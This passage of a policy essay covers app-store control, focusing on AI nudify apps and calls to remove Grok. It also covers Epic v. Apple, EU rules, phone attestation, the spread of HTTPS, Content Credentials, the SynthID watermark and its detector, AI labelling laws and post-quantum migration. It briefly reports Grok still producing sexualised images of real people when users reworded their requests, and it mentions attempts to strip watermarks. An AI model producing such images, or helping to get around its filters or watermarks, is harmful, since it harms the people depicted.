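AI apps are hard to review because much of their behaviour depends on a model that runs on a remote server. One app in the test sent its users' pictures to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The app's developer said they had not known that xAI's model, Grok, could produce such images, and then tightened the settings. Apple's signature covers the program on the phone, but the developer or the model's owner can change what the server does after Apple has approved the app.

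That excuse is only partly convincing, because the researchers found the apps by typing obvious words into the stores' own search boxes and trying the free features, which Apple and Google could also have done. Removals tended to follow outside pressure. After the April investigation, Apple took down 15 more apps and Google seven. In July, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported that the city attorney had sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. Apple then removed several, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). The problem remained in December, when Sherman (2026), who campaigns for tighter control of the stores, cited a *Wired* investigation in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. The investigation had found a network of over 400 apps that people could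 use to make sexual deepfakes.

None of this disproves the malware figures, because a nudify app may be safe for the phone it runs on and still harm the person in the photograph, who never agreed to the store's terms.

### The calls to remove Grok and X

In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real women and children with Grok. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes their warning that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators were proposing to use control of distribution to make an AI system safer. Either store could have stopped new downloads in a day, while a law about the model would have taken at least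 months to pass.

Apple privately threatened to remove Grok. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) described a letter to the senators, obtained by NBC News, in which Apple said it had found that X and Grok violated its rules and had demanded a content moderation plan. MacTech (2026) quoted Apple as concluding that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected an update to Grok, warned that it might remove the app, and approved a later version. Neither store removed either app.

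By April, such images appeared on X much less often, but NBC News found that Grok could still produce similar ones when users reworded their requests. In the Tech Transparency Project's tests, however, the Grok app refused to undress anyone. Different prompts could explain the conflicting findings.

Removal would have had limits. When Apple removed the social network Parler in 2021, people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and its website still worked, as Apple (2021) told two members of Congress. Grok and X also have websites. The threat of removal therefore works best on a company that wants to keep gaining phone users and can fix the fault quickly.

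Using the threat fairly is harder. Apple had asked Parler to respond within 24 hours, but it negotiated with xAI over several versions. The senators complained that both stores had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. Stores can use the same power against harmful AI products and against lawful apps that a government dislikes. Apple also had commercial reasons for caution. Fortune (2025) had reported the previous August that Musk was threatening to sue over the App Store's rankings of AI apps. Apple also builds ChatGPT, a competitor of Grok, into its phones, so removing Grok might have looked like a favour to a partner.

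Apple could have defended its threat more easily if it had published deadlines that applied equally to large and small developers. It could also have required xAI to switch off image editing in the app until the feature was fixed, so that people could keep using the rest of Grok.

### The commission and *Epic v. Apple*

Apple takes up to 30% of what people spend on digital goods in iPhone apps. In its petition, Apple describes this commission as payment for the tools, technology and customers it provides to developers. For years Apple also banned apps from telling customers about other ways to pay.

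Epic sued Apple in 2020. The trial judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims in 2021 but found that Apple's ban on directing customers to other payment methods broke California's unfair competition law by keeping information from customers. She ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to those methods. Apple's new rules, which took effect in January 2024, allowed links but charged developers up to 27% on purchases that customers made within seven days of following one.

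Smith (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, the ruling of a federal appeals court, explains why that left developers no better off. They would have to pay a card processor more than the 3% that Apple had taken off its fee, and some customers would give up on the way to the website. If c is Apple's commission on linked purchases, f is the cost of processing a payment and b is the share of customers who give up, a developer who otherwise pays 30% gains from a link only if

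(1 − b)(1 − c − f) > 0.70

Suppose payment processing costs 3.5% of the price. With a 27% commission on purchases made through an external link, the developer keeps at most 69.5% of the price, less than the 70% it would keep from an in-app sale, even if no customer abandons the purchase. With no commission, the link pays better than in-app sales as long as fewer than about 27% of customers abandon the purchase.

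Apple had made similar calculations. It considered either charging no commission but restricting the links, or charging 27% with fewer restrictions, and then chose both the 27% commission and the restrictions. One restriction was a full-screen warning, and staff discussed how to make it "scarier". Apple said the rules protected privacy and security. The trial judge found this was a pretext, and the appeals court agreed that she had good grounds. Apple showed no such warning before purchases of physical goods, and it allowed the supposedly dangerous type of link for other purposes.

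The courts allowed a narrower rule, under which Apple can show a neutral message that the customer is leaving for another company's site. The appeals court also held that a ban on all commissions went too far. It recommended a fee that covers Apple's necessary costs and some payment for its intellectual property, but nothing for security and privacy features. If courts adopt that approach, Apple will have less reason to present a charge as a safety measure.

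The case is now before the US Supreme Court, which accepted it on 30 June. The court's notice, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), limits the review to whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct. In August, Apple proposed a 15% commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. At that rate, by the formula above, a link would pay off only if fewer than about 14% of customers gave up.

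Developers currently pay Apple nothing on sales made through links in their American apps, but Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) warned that this could change in 2027. The Supreme Court will hear arguments in Apple's appeal on 11 January, but it will not decide whether Apple's store makes phones safer. Spotify, Microsoft and 32 states support Epic, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026). AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reported that the US government's lawyers took a view of contempt close to Apple's.

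### What the European Union required

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms that it designates as gatekeepers, and Apple and Google have had to comply since March 2024. They must let users install other app stores, let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere, and give other companies free access to the phone features that their own products use. The Act allows exceptions to protect the integrity of the device, but only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper can justify them.

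Apple responded by separating its security checks from its review of content. It still checks every app for malware and fraud, a process it calls notarisation, before European iPhones will install it from another store, but it no longer judges whether the app's content is in good taste. In February 2025 an app for viewing pornography became available to European iPhone owners through the independent store AltStore PAL. Apple had notarised it but protested that such apps put children at risk.

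The American trial judge had anticipated this arrangement in 2021. She accepted that unrestricted distribution would probably make iPhones less secure, but found that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute. Apple already notarises Mac software in a similar way. On this evidence, screening for malware did not require a single store. Parents who relied on Apple's standards of taste lost some protection, although a setting that blocks other stores on a child's phone would restore most of it.

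The disputes since then have mostly concerned money. Under its first European terms, Apple charged large developers €0.50 a year for each user's first installation beyond a million, even if the app came from another store. A free app with three million such installations would have owed

(3,000,000 − 1,000,000) × €0.50 = €1,000,000 a year

Apple later exempted developers with no revenue. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and Apple appealed. The Commission also took the preliminary view that Apple's fees and conditions were discouraging developers from using other stores. Apple changed its terms again that June, but MacPaw, a Ukrainian company, announced in early 2026 that it would close its iPhone store, and blamed terms that were complicated and still changing.

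### Features that Europeans had to wait for

Apple has also held back products from the EU. In June 2024 it postponed its AI features there, and they reached European iPhones the following spring. In September 2025 it delayed live translation through its AirPods headphones. It also said it had found no secure way to offer iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, while giving other companies the same access. Apple says that a feature has to work with competitors' products from the start, and that some requests would expose data that even Apple cannot see, such as the contents of notifications.

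The Commission answered that the Act does not require any company to lower its privacy standards. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the 2024 delay as an admission that Apple was using its AI features to disable competition.

Both explanations could be partly true. Sharing access to notifications safely takes engineering work, since a badly made headphone app could leak private messages. But live translation reached the EU about three months after Apple announced the delay, so at least that problem was solvable. Apple could respond more narrowly by publishing the specific risk and letting the Commission's engineers examine it before the launch. Such delays can affect trust infrastructure as well as conveniences. For whatever reason, Europeans with the newest iPhones could not capture reference photographs when Apple introduced the feature.

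### Which phones count as genuine

A company can control which software people use without owning the store they get it from. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app ask whether the phone it is running on is genuine. When a customer opens a bank's app, the check works roughly as follows:

1. The app asks Google's software on the phone for a verdict and includes a value that ties the request to this transaction.
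2. Google checks whether the app is an unaltered copy and whether the phone is a certified Android device. For the strictest check it relies on a signed statement from the phone's hardware, much like the attestations that secure enclaves produce.
3. Google returns a protected verdict, which the app passes to the bank.
4. The bank decides whether to let the customer in.

Banks have a good reason to ask, because malware that has taken over the operating system can read passwords and change payments, and the bank may have to cover the loss.

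The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security protections, object that the service partly tests whether Google has approved a phone's software. Even with the latest security updates, GrapheneOS meets only the lowest of the three main levels because Google has not certified it. A certified phone that has gone years without an update can still reach the middle level. In 2025, Google began requiring phones on newer versions of Android to have a security update from the past year to reach the highest level. This partly addresses the complaint, but only for apps that require that level.

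Android already provides a narrower check, in which the phone's hardware can sign a statement that includes the key used to verify its operating system. GrapheneOS publishes its keys so that banks can add them to their own trust lists. But each bank has to decide which systems to trust, and a small bank may prefer to rely on Google's check rather than maintain a list for a few hundred customers. An independent laboratory could test operating systems against published criteria and keep a shared list. The laboratory would also be a gatekeeper, but it wouldn't sell a competing operating system.

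### Anderson's warning about switching costs

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, foresaw much of this in the early 2000s. Microsoft, Intel and other companies were then planning "trusted computing", in which a PC's hardware would prove to others which software it was running. Anderson warned that software makers could use it to make leaving them more expensive. The most a supplier can charge before a customer leaves is roughly

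highest price = price of the alternative + cost of switching

Anderson's example is a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office for a free program. With ordinary files, it mainly has to convert documents and retrain its staff. If a thousand clients have sent it documents that only approved software can open, it also needs permission from each of them. Suppose conversion and training cost $50,000, and getting each permission takes $100 of staff time. The cost of switching rises from $50,000 to $150,000, and Microsoft can raise its price accordingly without improving the product.

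Locked office documents never became common in the way Anderson feared. The same mechanism did appear on phones, where banks and other services take the place of the clients. If someone uses 40 apps and each has a 5% chance of rejecting an uncertified system, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

Many separate decisions to rely on the same trust list keep that person on Google's version of Android. Each bank may be acting sensibly to prevent fraud, and none intends the lock-in. Public services can add to it. In 2025 the developers of a European age-verification app listed Play Integrity checks among their plans. Critics objected that people might then need a phone approved by Google or Apple to prove their age.

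### Google's rules for developers outside its store

In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would block apps from developers who had not verified their identity, including apps from outside Google Play. It scheduled the rule to begin in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and to spread to other countries from 2027. Google compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Criminals whose app is blocked can currently return the next day under another name, and verification makes that harder.

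F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android software, said Google's registration rule for developers would end the project in its present form. Many of its apps come from volunteers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous, and F-Droid said it could not force them to register with Google. Handing over identity documents might endanger the developer of a tool for avoiding censorship, while a criminal gang can get around the rule by paying somebody else to register.

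Google softened the plan after these complaints. It offered students and hobbyists a free account for sharing apps with a small number of devices, and in March 2026 it described a way for experienced users to install unverified apps. They have to switch on a developer setting, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The delay is meant to interrupt a scam in which a caller frightens someone into installing a fake banking app during the call. After the wait, the owner can still choose to install the app.

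This exception weakens the case for the original rule. If a delay stops most of the fraud, Google did not need to block every anonymous developer. The delay still drives some customers away from legitimate stores, since few people will wait a day to try a free calendar app.

### Comparing phones before and after stores open

Apple's changes in Europe make a better test possible than comparing Android with iPhones. Researchers could compare the rate of malware infections on European iPhones before and after March 2024 with the rate on American iPhones, whose owners still had only one store:

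effect of opening = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

If infections rose from 40 to 50 per 100,000 phones in Europe and from 40 to 46 in the United States, allowing other app stores would account for about four extra infections per 100,000, provided nothing else had affected the two places differently. Japan, where Apple allowed other stores in December 2025, could serve as a second comparison. The researchers would also need to record money lost to fraud, prices, and how many people had installed another store. If hardly anyone had, a low number of infections would be weak evidence that open distribution is safe.

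Google's timetable allows the opposite test because developer verification starts in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand before it reaches their neighbours. Banks there could report whether losses to fake apps fell more than in countries without the rule, or whether criminals moved to websites and phone calls. F-Droid and similar stores could count the legitimate apps that disappeared. Apple and Google hold most of the infection data, so regulators would have to require them to share it with researchers neither company pays.

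## How fast protections spread: HTTPS, content credentials and watermarks

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in a day, and supporters of vertical integration expect one company to add a protection just as quickly. They can cite WhatsApp, which encrypted more than a billion people's messages in a year and a half, and contrast it with HTTPS, the secure form of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTPS runs over TLS, an open standard, and took more than 20 years to cover half of the pages people opened.

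### Twenty-one years to reach half the web

Netscape released SSL, the forerunner of TLS, in 1995. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, a study by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla, reports that HTTPS still protected under 30% of the pages Firefox users loaded in 2014. At the end of 2016, the digital rights group EFF announced that, by some measures, most page loads in Firefox and Chrome were encrypted for the first time.

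| Date | Share of page loads over HTTPS | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Under 30% | Firefox |
| 2015 | 30–45% | Chrome |
| Late 2016 | Just over half, by some measures | Firefox and Chrome |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% | Chrome |
| End of 2024 | Over 80% | Firefox |

The last two rows differ partly because Mozilla's long-running count misses some secure pages. Small choices in counting can greatly affect the results. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, gives the example of two people who search Google for cats and read the same nine insecure pages. One opens every result in a new tab, so the Google page is the only secure load out of 10. The other goes back to Google between results, so half the loads are secure. A gap of a few percentage points between two browsers therefore means little, but every count shows the same steep rise in HTTPS after 2015.

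The share of page loads also overstates how many websites had adopted HTTPS. In April 2018, Thompson, Savage and colleagues pointed out that most page visits were secure because a minority of popular sites supported it.

Standards committees caused little of the delay in HTTPS adoption. The IETF published TLS 1.0 less than four years after Netscape released SSL, and the other 17 years passed while website owners decided whether to use it. Online shops needed HTTPS to take credit cards, but the owner of a recipe site had little reason to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it when readers had not asked for protection.

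### Free certificates, search ranking and warnings

Several things changed for website owners between 2014 and 2018, and the dates help to separate their effects.

In August 2014, Google began ranking secure sites higher in its search results, a change it described as "a very lightweight signal" (quoted in Felt et al.). Using Firefox's figures, the security researcher Scott Helme found that the HTTPS share was then growing by about one percentage point every four months. Growth stayed that slow for more than a year after the ranking change, so ranking alone can't have persuaded many site owners to adopt HTTPS.

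Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates and software that fetched them automatically. The software uses a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment):

1. The website's server asks for a certificate for its address.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value for the server to publish at that address.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up the address and finds the value, which shows that whoever asked controls the site.
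4. It issues the certificate. The server installs it and repeats the process before it expires.

Let's Encrypt had been using ACME for more than three years when the IETF made it a standard in March 2019. As with SSL, one organisation got a protocol working first and a standards body took it over later.

Helme found that HTTPS adoption grew by about one percentage point a month after Let's Encrypt opened. Going from 30% to 80% takes just over four years at that rate, compared with almost 17 years at the earlier rate of three points a year.

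Helme credits free certificates, but large hosting companies also began switching on HTTPS for all their customers. EFF, quoted by Price (2016), attributed a sizeable part of the growth to hosts such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace, whose customers did not have to do anything. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company with a million small customers could not sensibly have bought each of them a certificate, even at $16. WordPress.com used Let's Encrypt for customers with their own domain names. EFF also mentioned better server capacity and news about government surveillance, and the White House had ordered American federal websites to use HTTPS.

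HTTPS's share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in the year before Chrome and Firefox started warning people about insecure pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, in early 2017. The warnings came too late to explain this first surge, though some site owners may have been preparing for them, since Google had announced them in advance.

The warnings probably had more effect on large companies. Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*, from October 2017, reported that 71 of the web's top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 a year earlier. In Japan, the share of secure traffic in Chrome on Windows rose from 31% to 55% in a year as sites like Rakuten and Yahoo Japan switched. These businesses could always afford certificates, so price had not held them back. In July 2018 Chrome began labelling every HTTP page "Not secure".

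Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, search ranking and browsers' decision to reserve some powerful features for secure pages among the causes of HTTPS's spread, but do not estimate how much each contributed. Judging by the dates, automation and hosting companies' defaults did the most to move small websites to HTTPS, browser warnings pushed large websites to switch, and search ranking mattered least.

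### The last few per cent

Growth in HTTPS use in Chrome levelled off around 2020. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the remaining insecure traffic went to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom a certificate authority could issue a certificate. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share on Linux computers from 84% to nearly 97%. Many of the remaining public sites used HTTP only briefly, to redirect visitors to a secure page, but an attacker on the same network can use that moment to send them somewhere else.

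Firefox offers a strict mode that asks before opening any insecure page, but only about two million people ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced on 21 October that Chrome asks all users for permission by default before it makes an insecure connection. In an earlier trial that covered only public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Photographers have to select Apple's Reference mode before each session, so they may be as reluctant to use it as Firefox users were to use strict mode.

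HTTPS has spread unevenly. In early 2025, Firefox users loaded 96.8% of pages securely in North America, but 72.2% in ten of the world's least developed countries and about half in Sudan. Even so, HTTPS protects people across competing companies' browsers and servers. WhatsApp spread encryption much faster, but only to its own users.

### Content Credentials: quick to sign, slow to display

C2PA published the first version of its standard in January 2022, 11 months after its founding, and had more than 500 member companies by August 2026. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in October 2023. OpenAI began attaching them to its AI images in early 2024. Samsung followed in January 2025 with credentials for AI-edited pictures on its Galaxy S25 phones, and that August Google introduced the Pixel 10, which signs every photograph taken with its camera app. The Japanese journalist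 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes Sony's 2025 PXW-Z300 as the first camcorder to support the standard.

That is respectable for a coalition. Apple's rival camera system arrived three years after Leica's, though it also gives stronger protection at the sensor.

Keeping the credentials attached has proved harder. Broadcasters want an unbroken record "from glass to glass", meaning from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. 小寺, reporting on an October 2026 summit in Tokyo, found that Adobe's Premiere could handle credentials but specialist news-editing programs could not. A broadcaster's archives, video servers and encoders need support too. Suppose a clip passes through five systems, and each has an 80% chance of preserving the record. The chance that it survives all five is

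0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Labelling fails most often on social media platforms. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight of them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, in a description they had to open. Google and Meta, which own three of the eight, both sat on C2PA's steering committee, and Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* lists LinkedIn and TikTok as adopters. The *Post* tested only one video, but in a larger test that month by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

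Platforms now have roughly as little incentive to support content credentials as the owner of the recipe site had to adopt HTTPS in 2010. Preserving and displaying credentials takes engineering time, and a "made with AI" label may make a popular post less popular, while most of the benefit goes to viewers. For website owners, this changed when hosting companies set up HTTPS for them and browsers began marking sites without it as not secure. No one with comparable reach has yet made credentials automatic for photographs or flagged photographs that lack them.

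### How SynthID marks a picture

Google had an easier job deploying its SynthID watermark because it also controlled the image generator and the detector. Google's AI laboratory introduced SynthID in August 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023), and Google uses it on all the images its AI makes.

The image version consists of two neural networks. After a generator finishes a picture, the first network, the encoder, makes small changes across its pixels:

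marked picture = original picture + change(original picture, message)

The changes depend on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a watermark from one picture to another. The second network, the decoder, receives only the marked picture. It produces a score for how likely a watermark is and estimates the message, which can identify the customer whose system made the picture. Google trains the networks on pictures it has cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, so that the watermark survives ordinary editing.

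A stronger watermark survives more editing but becomes visible, and a longer message is harder to recover. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for partner companies that fits a 136-bit message into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. They applied 30 kinds of alteration to 10,000 images. With the alterations at their most severe and the threshold set to give 0.1% false alarms, SynthID-O detected 99.72% of watermarked pictures. Meta's open-source Watermark Anything, the best competing method they tested, detected 83.37%.

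These are Google's own results for a partner version, and its public detector may perform differently. They also cover ordinary edits, not an expert's attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks resource-intensive.

SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator, including other companies', which let it spread quickly. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's totals as more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. By October 2026 Google was reporting 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026), an average increase of about 570 million a day since May.

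Gowal and colleagues' count of ten billion included individual video frames, and a ten-second clip may contain 240 of them. The later totals count images and videos, so the figures aren't directly comparable. None of them shows what share of the world's AI images carry the mark.

### The public detector

Google began applying its SynthID watermark long before it let the public check for it. Anyone may write a verification tool for Content Credentials, so the public could verify them from the start. SynthID had no general public detector for more than two years after its launch. Google first added checks for its own marks to products such as Gemini. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone site for everyone in October 2026, more than three years after the launch.

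Google's SynthID Detector reports whether it detects a watermark in an uploaded picture, video or sound file. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google sets daily limits, keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, and forbids people to check files in bulk with software. A Google representative told Simons that people cannot check a file without logging in.

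These conditions are workable for an editor with one suspicious photograph, but not for a picture agency that receives 20,000 files a day or a researcher measuring how much of a social network's content is AI-made. Google has a security reason for the ban on bulk checking, since repeated queries can help an attacker learn how to remove the mark. But Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to end up checking most of what people share on the web. If bulk checking needs Google's permission, Google will decide which platforms, agencies and researchers can do it.

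People make about a million checks a day, according to Google, or roughly one for every 570 items it marks. Automatic checks by platforms would protect far more people than a website they have to remember to visit.

### Has a private watermark become the standard?

A technology becomes a de facto standard when most of an industry uses it, even if no standards body has adopted it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose marks the public detector can read, with Apple to follow. OpenAI's decision is the most telling because it competes directly with Google and had announced its own invisible watermark for images. Gowal and colleagues noted that OpenAI had still not released that watermark in October 2025, and by May 2026 it had adopted Google's.

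Although Google and OpenAI shared a watermark, Simons explains that until the public site opened, Gemini could read only Google's marks and OpenAI's website could read only OpenAI's. Google has also named the audio company ElevenLabs as an adopter, but when the site opened, ElevenLabs was not on the list of companies whose marks the site could read.

Other large companies have not adopted SynthID. Meta and Microsoft have published their own watermarking models, and people can run many open image generators at home without adding any watermark. SynthID is the leading private watermark and has a good claim to be the standard among the largest American AI companies, but it does not yet cover the whole industry.

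If it did, dependence on Google would become a bigger concern. Nobody can update the mark in a picture once it has been posted, so the detector has to keep recognising every old version. If Google closed the detector or began charging for it, people could no longer read the marks in billions of existing pictures. C2PA signatures avoid this dependence because anyone with the specification and the right certificates can check them. Gowal and colleagues hope that cryptographic signatures will eventually let the public detect watermarks independently, but they list this as future work.

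Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have demonstrated a way for browsers to check different companies' watermarks without those companies sharing one secret design. Each picture carries two marks. The first, which uses Adobe's open-source TrustMark, identifies the company whose watermark is the second. The browser then loads that company's decoder, reads the second mark and retrieves the picture's Content Credentials. New companies could join without permission from Google or Adobe. However, a forger could target the open first mark, and a browser that could not find it would not know which decoder to try.

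### Coverage and accuracy

An editor who finds no watermark needs to know how many AI images carry one. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that half of all images are AI-made and that a share c of those carry the mark. The detector finds a share d of marked images and wrongly flags a share f of unmarked ones. It then finds nothing on this share of AI images:

u = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − f)

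Because half of all images are AI-made, the chance that an image is AI-made when the detector finds nothing is

u ÷ [u + (1 − f)]

SynthID-O's published rates are d = 0.9972 and f = 0.001. If 60% of AI images carry the mark, u is about 0.401 and the chance is 0.401 ÷ 1.400, or about 29%. If 90% carry it, the chance falls to about 9%. The table compares this with a detector that finds only 83.37% of marks, as Meta's method did in Google's test.

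| Share of AI images with the mark | Chance of AI if the better detector finds nothing | Chance of AI if the weaker detector finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 43% |
| 60% | 29% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 20% |
| 99% | 1% | 15% |

At 60% coverage, even a perfect detector would leave the chance at about 29%. The weaker detector at 90% coverage is more useful than the better one at 60%. An open watermark that nearly every company adopted could therefore give an editor more information than a better private one with fewer users, as long as publishing it did not make it too easy to remove. Accuracy matters more once coverage is very high.

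A positive result is more reliable, though it also depends on the share of submitted images that are AI-made. If half are AI-made and coverage is 60%, a detected mark correctly identifies an AI-made image about 99.8% of the time. If only 1% of an agency's pictures are AI-made, that figure falls to about 86% for the same detector, because there are many more real photographs that can trigger false alarms.

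Average coverage also overstates how well the system protects against deliberate deception. Someone making a birthday card uses whatever generator is at hand, but a propagandist can choose one that adds no mark. Even if 90% of all images are marked, the share among the most harmful images may be far below 60%.

### What the law requires

Legislators could raise coverage, as hosting companies and browser makers did for HTTPS. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

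The Act requires methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't name a technology. Drafts of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is enough alone. A company could meet this with Content Credentials and SynthID, or with other products that do the same two jobs. Of the Act's four criteria, Google would find interoperability the hardest to claim for its watermark while only Google can offer a detector for every partner's marks.

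California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool that other people's software can use without going through the website. Google's ban on bulk checking at its public site may conflict with this requirement, although Google could provide another route, and the law lets providers set reasonable limits for security.

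From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to look for provenance data in the files that people upload, show users what it contains, and avoid knowingly stripping it out. The rule applies to data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law doesn't mention C2PA, but C2PA fits that description much better than SynthID does. If California enforces the rule, it could get platforms to preserve and display Content Credentials, which *The Washington Post*'s test showed they had not done voluntarily. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must be able to attach provenance data.

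Neither law can reach every generator. Someone running an open model at home can remove the step that adds a watermark, and a developer in another country may ignore both laws.

### Replacing old cryptography

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that most signatures and secure connections use, in open and integrated systems alike. The US standards agency NIST published the first replacements, known as post-quantum methods, in August 2024.

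Encryption came first, because an eavesdropper can record a conversation today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Signal added post-quantum protection to its messages in September 2023, and Apple added it to iMessage in March 2024. Chrome turned it on for desktop web connections in April 2024. By late October 2025, post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic that reached Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic.

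The open web took 21 years to encrypt half of its page loads, but only about 18 months to get this far with an upgrade. Website owners had little to do this time because a few browser makers updated their programs automatically, and Cloudflare and other large hosts updated the servers. Apple was able to move sooner where it controlled both ends. It protected iMessage in March 2024 but didn't bring the same kind of protection to iPhones' ordinary web connections until September 2025.

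Signatures are taking longer, partly because the new ones are so large. A typical secure connection to a website involves about five signatures and two public keys. With the common older method, ECDSA P-256, each takes up 64 bytes. With the smallest version of NIST's main replacement, ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a key 1,312:

old method: 5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes

new method: 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

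Sending 33 times as much data before a page starts to load would slow many connections. Google and Cloudflare have been testing certificates based on Merkle trees, the data structure used in transparency logs. A certificate authority signs the root of a tree that covers a large batch of websites, and each website sends a short proof that it belongs to the batch.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a quicker switch to its replacements, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The replacements have also come under scrutiny after Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on some related mathematical problems on 30 November. NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it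 remained confident in its standards. On the same day, Google set its March 2027 deadline for certificate authorities' P-256 keys in Chrome.

Google can enforce that deadline because Chrome updates itself and certificates expire. Much of the trust infrastructure for AI has neither advantage. Intel's enclaves sign their attestations with P-256 keys, and a server may stay in use for years. Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, from 2025, accepts P-256 and several other signature methods, all of which a large quantum computer could break. Replacing these methods would require hundreds of companies to update their cameras, editing programs and verification tools. Apple, which designed its reference image signature to last for decades, can change its single signing service and the software that checks the signatures.

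Photographs that already exist need separate treatment. Once somebody can forge the old signatures, a court will no longer be able to tell a real photograph from 2026 from a fake that a forger signed in 2040 and dated 2026. An archive can prevent this by having a time-stamping service sign each file again, with its original signature, while the old method is still secure:

new time-stamp = Sign(post-quantum key, H(file, old signature), time)

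The new time-stamp proves that the old signature existed before anyone could have forged it. A large news agency can automatically add new time-stamps to its whole archive, but a bystander whose old phone holds the only picture of an event probably won't know that the signature needs renewing.

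## Agent identity, signed models and outside evaluation

Browser makers hold the trust lists for websites, phone makers hold them for apps, and C2PA holds one for photographs. Nobody yet holds a comparable list for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions for someone, such as shopping. There is also no such list yet for model files, the people who test models or the chips that train them.

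| | What somebody has to prove | Who offers it | What is open | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which service sent a request, and for whom | Cloudflare, Google, Visa, Mastercard and others | The signing protocol, but not the approval programmes | Working on live websites, though most requests carry no signature |
| Signed models | The files are the ones the developer released | An open-source project backed by Google, NVIDIA and others | The format, the software and the choice of signer | NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue |
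| Outside evaluation | The model is as safe as its developer reports | Government institutes, non-profits and companies | Some of the test software, but seldom the model | Mostly voluntary |
| Chip verification | A chip is where its owner claims, or doing what its owner claims | NVIDIA for location, researchers for the rest | Published designs, and part of NVIDIA's software | Optional for location, otherwise experimental |

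### Which agent is calling

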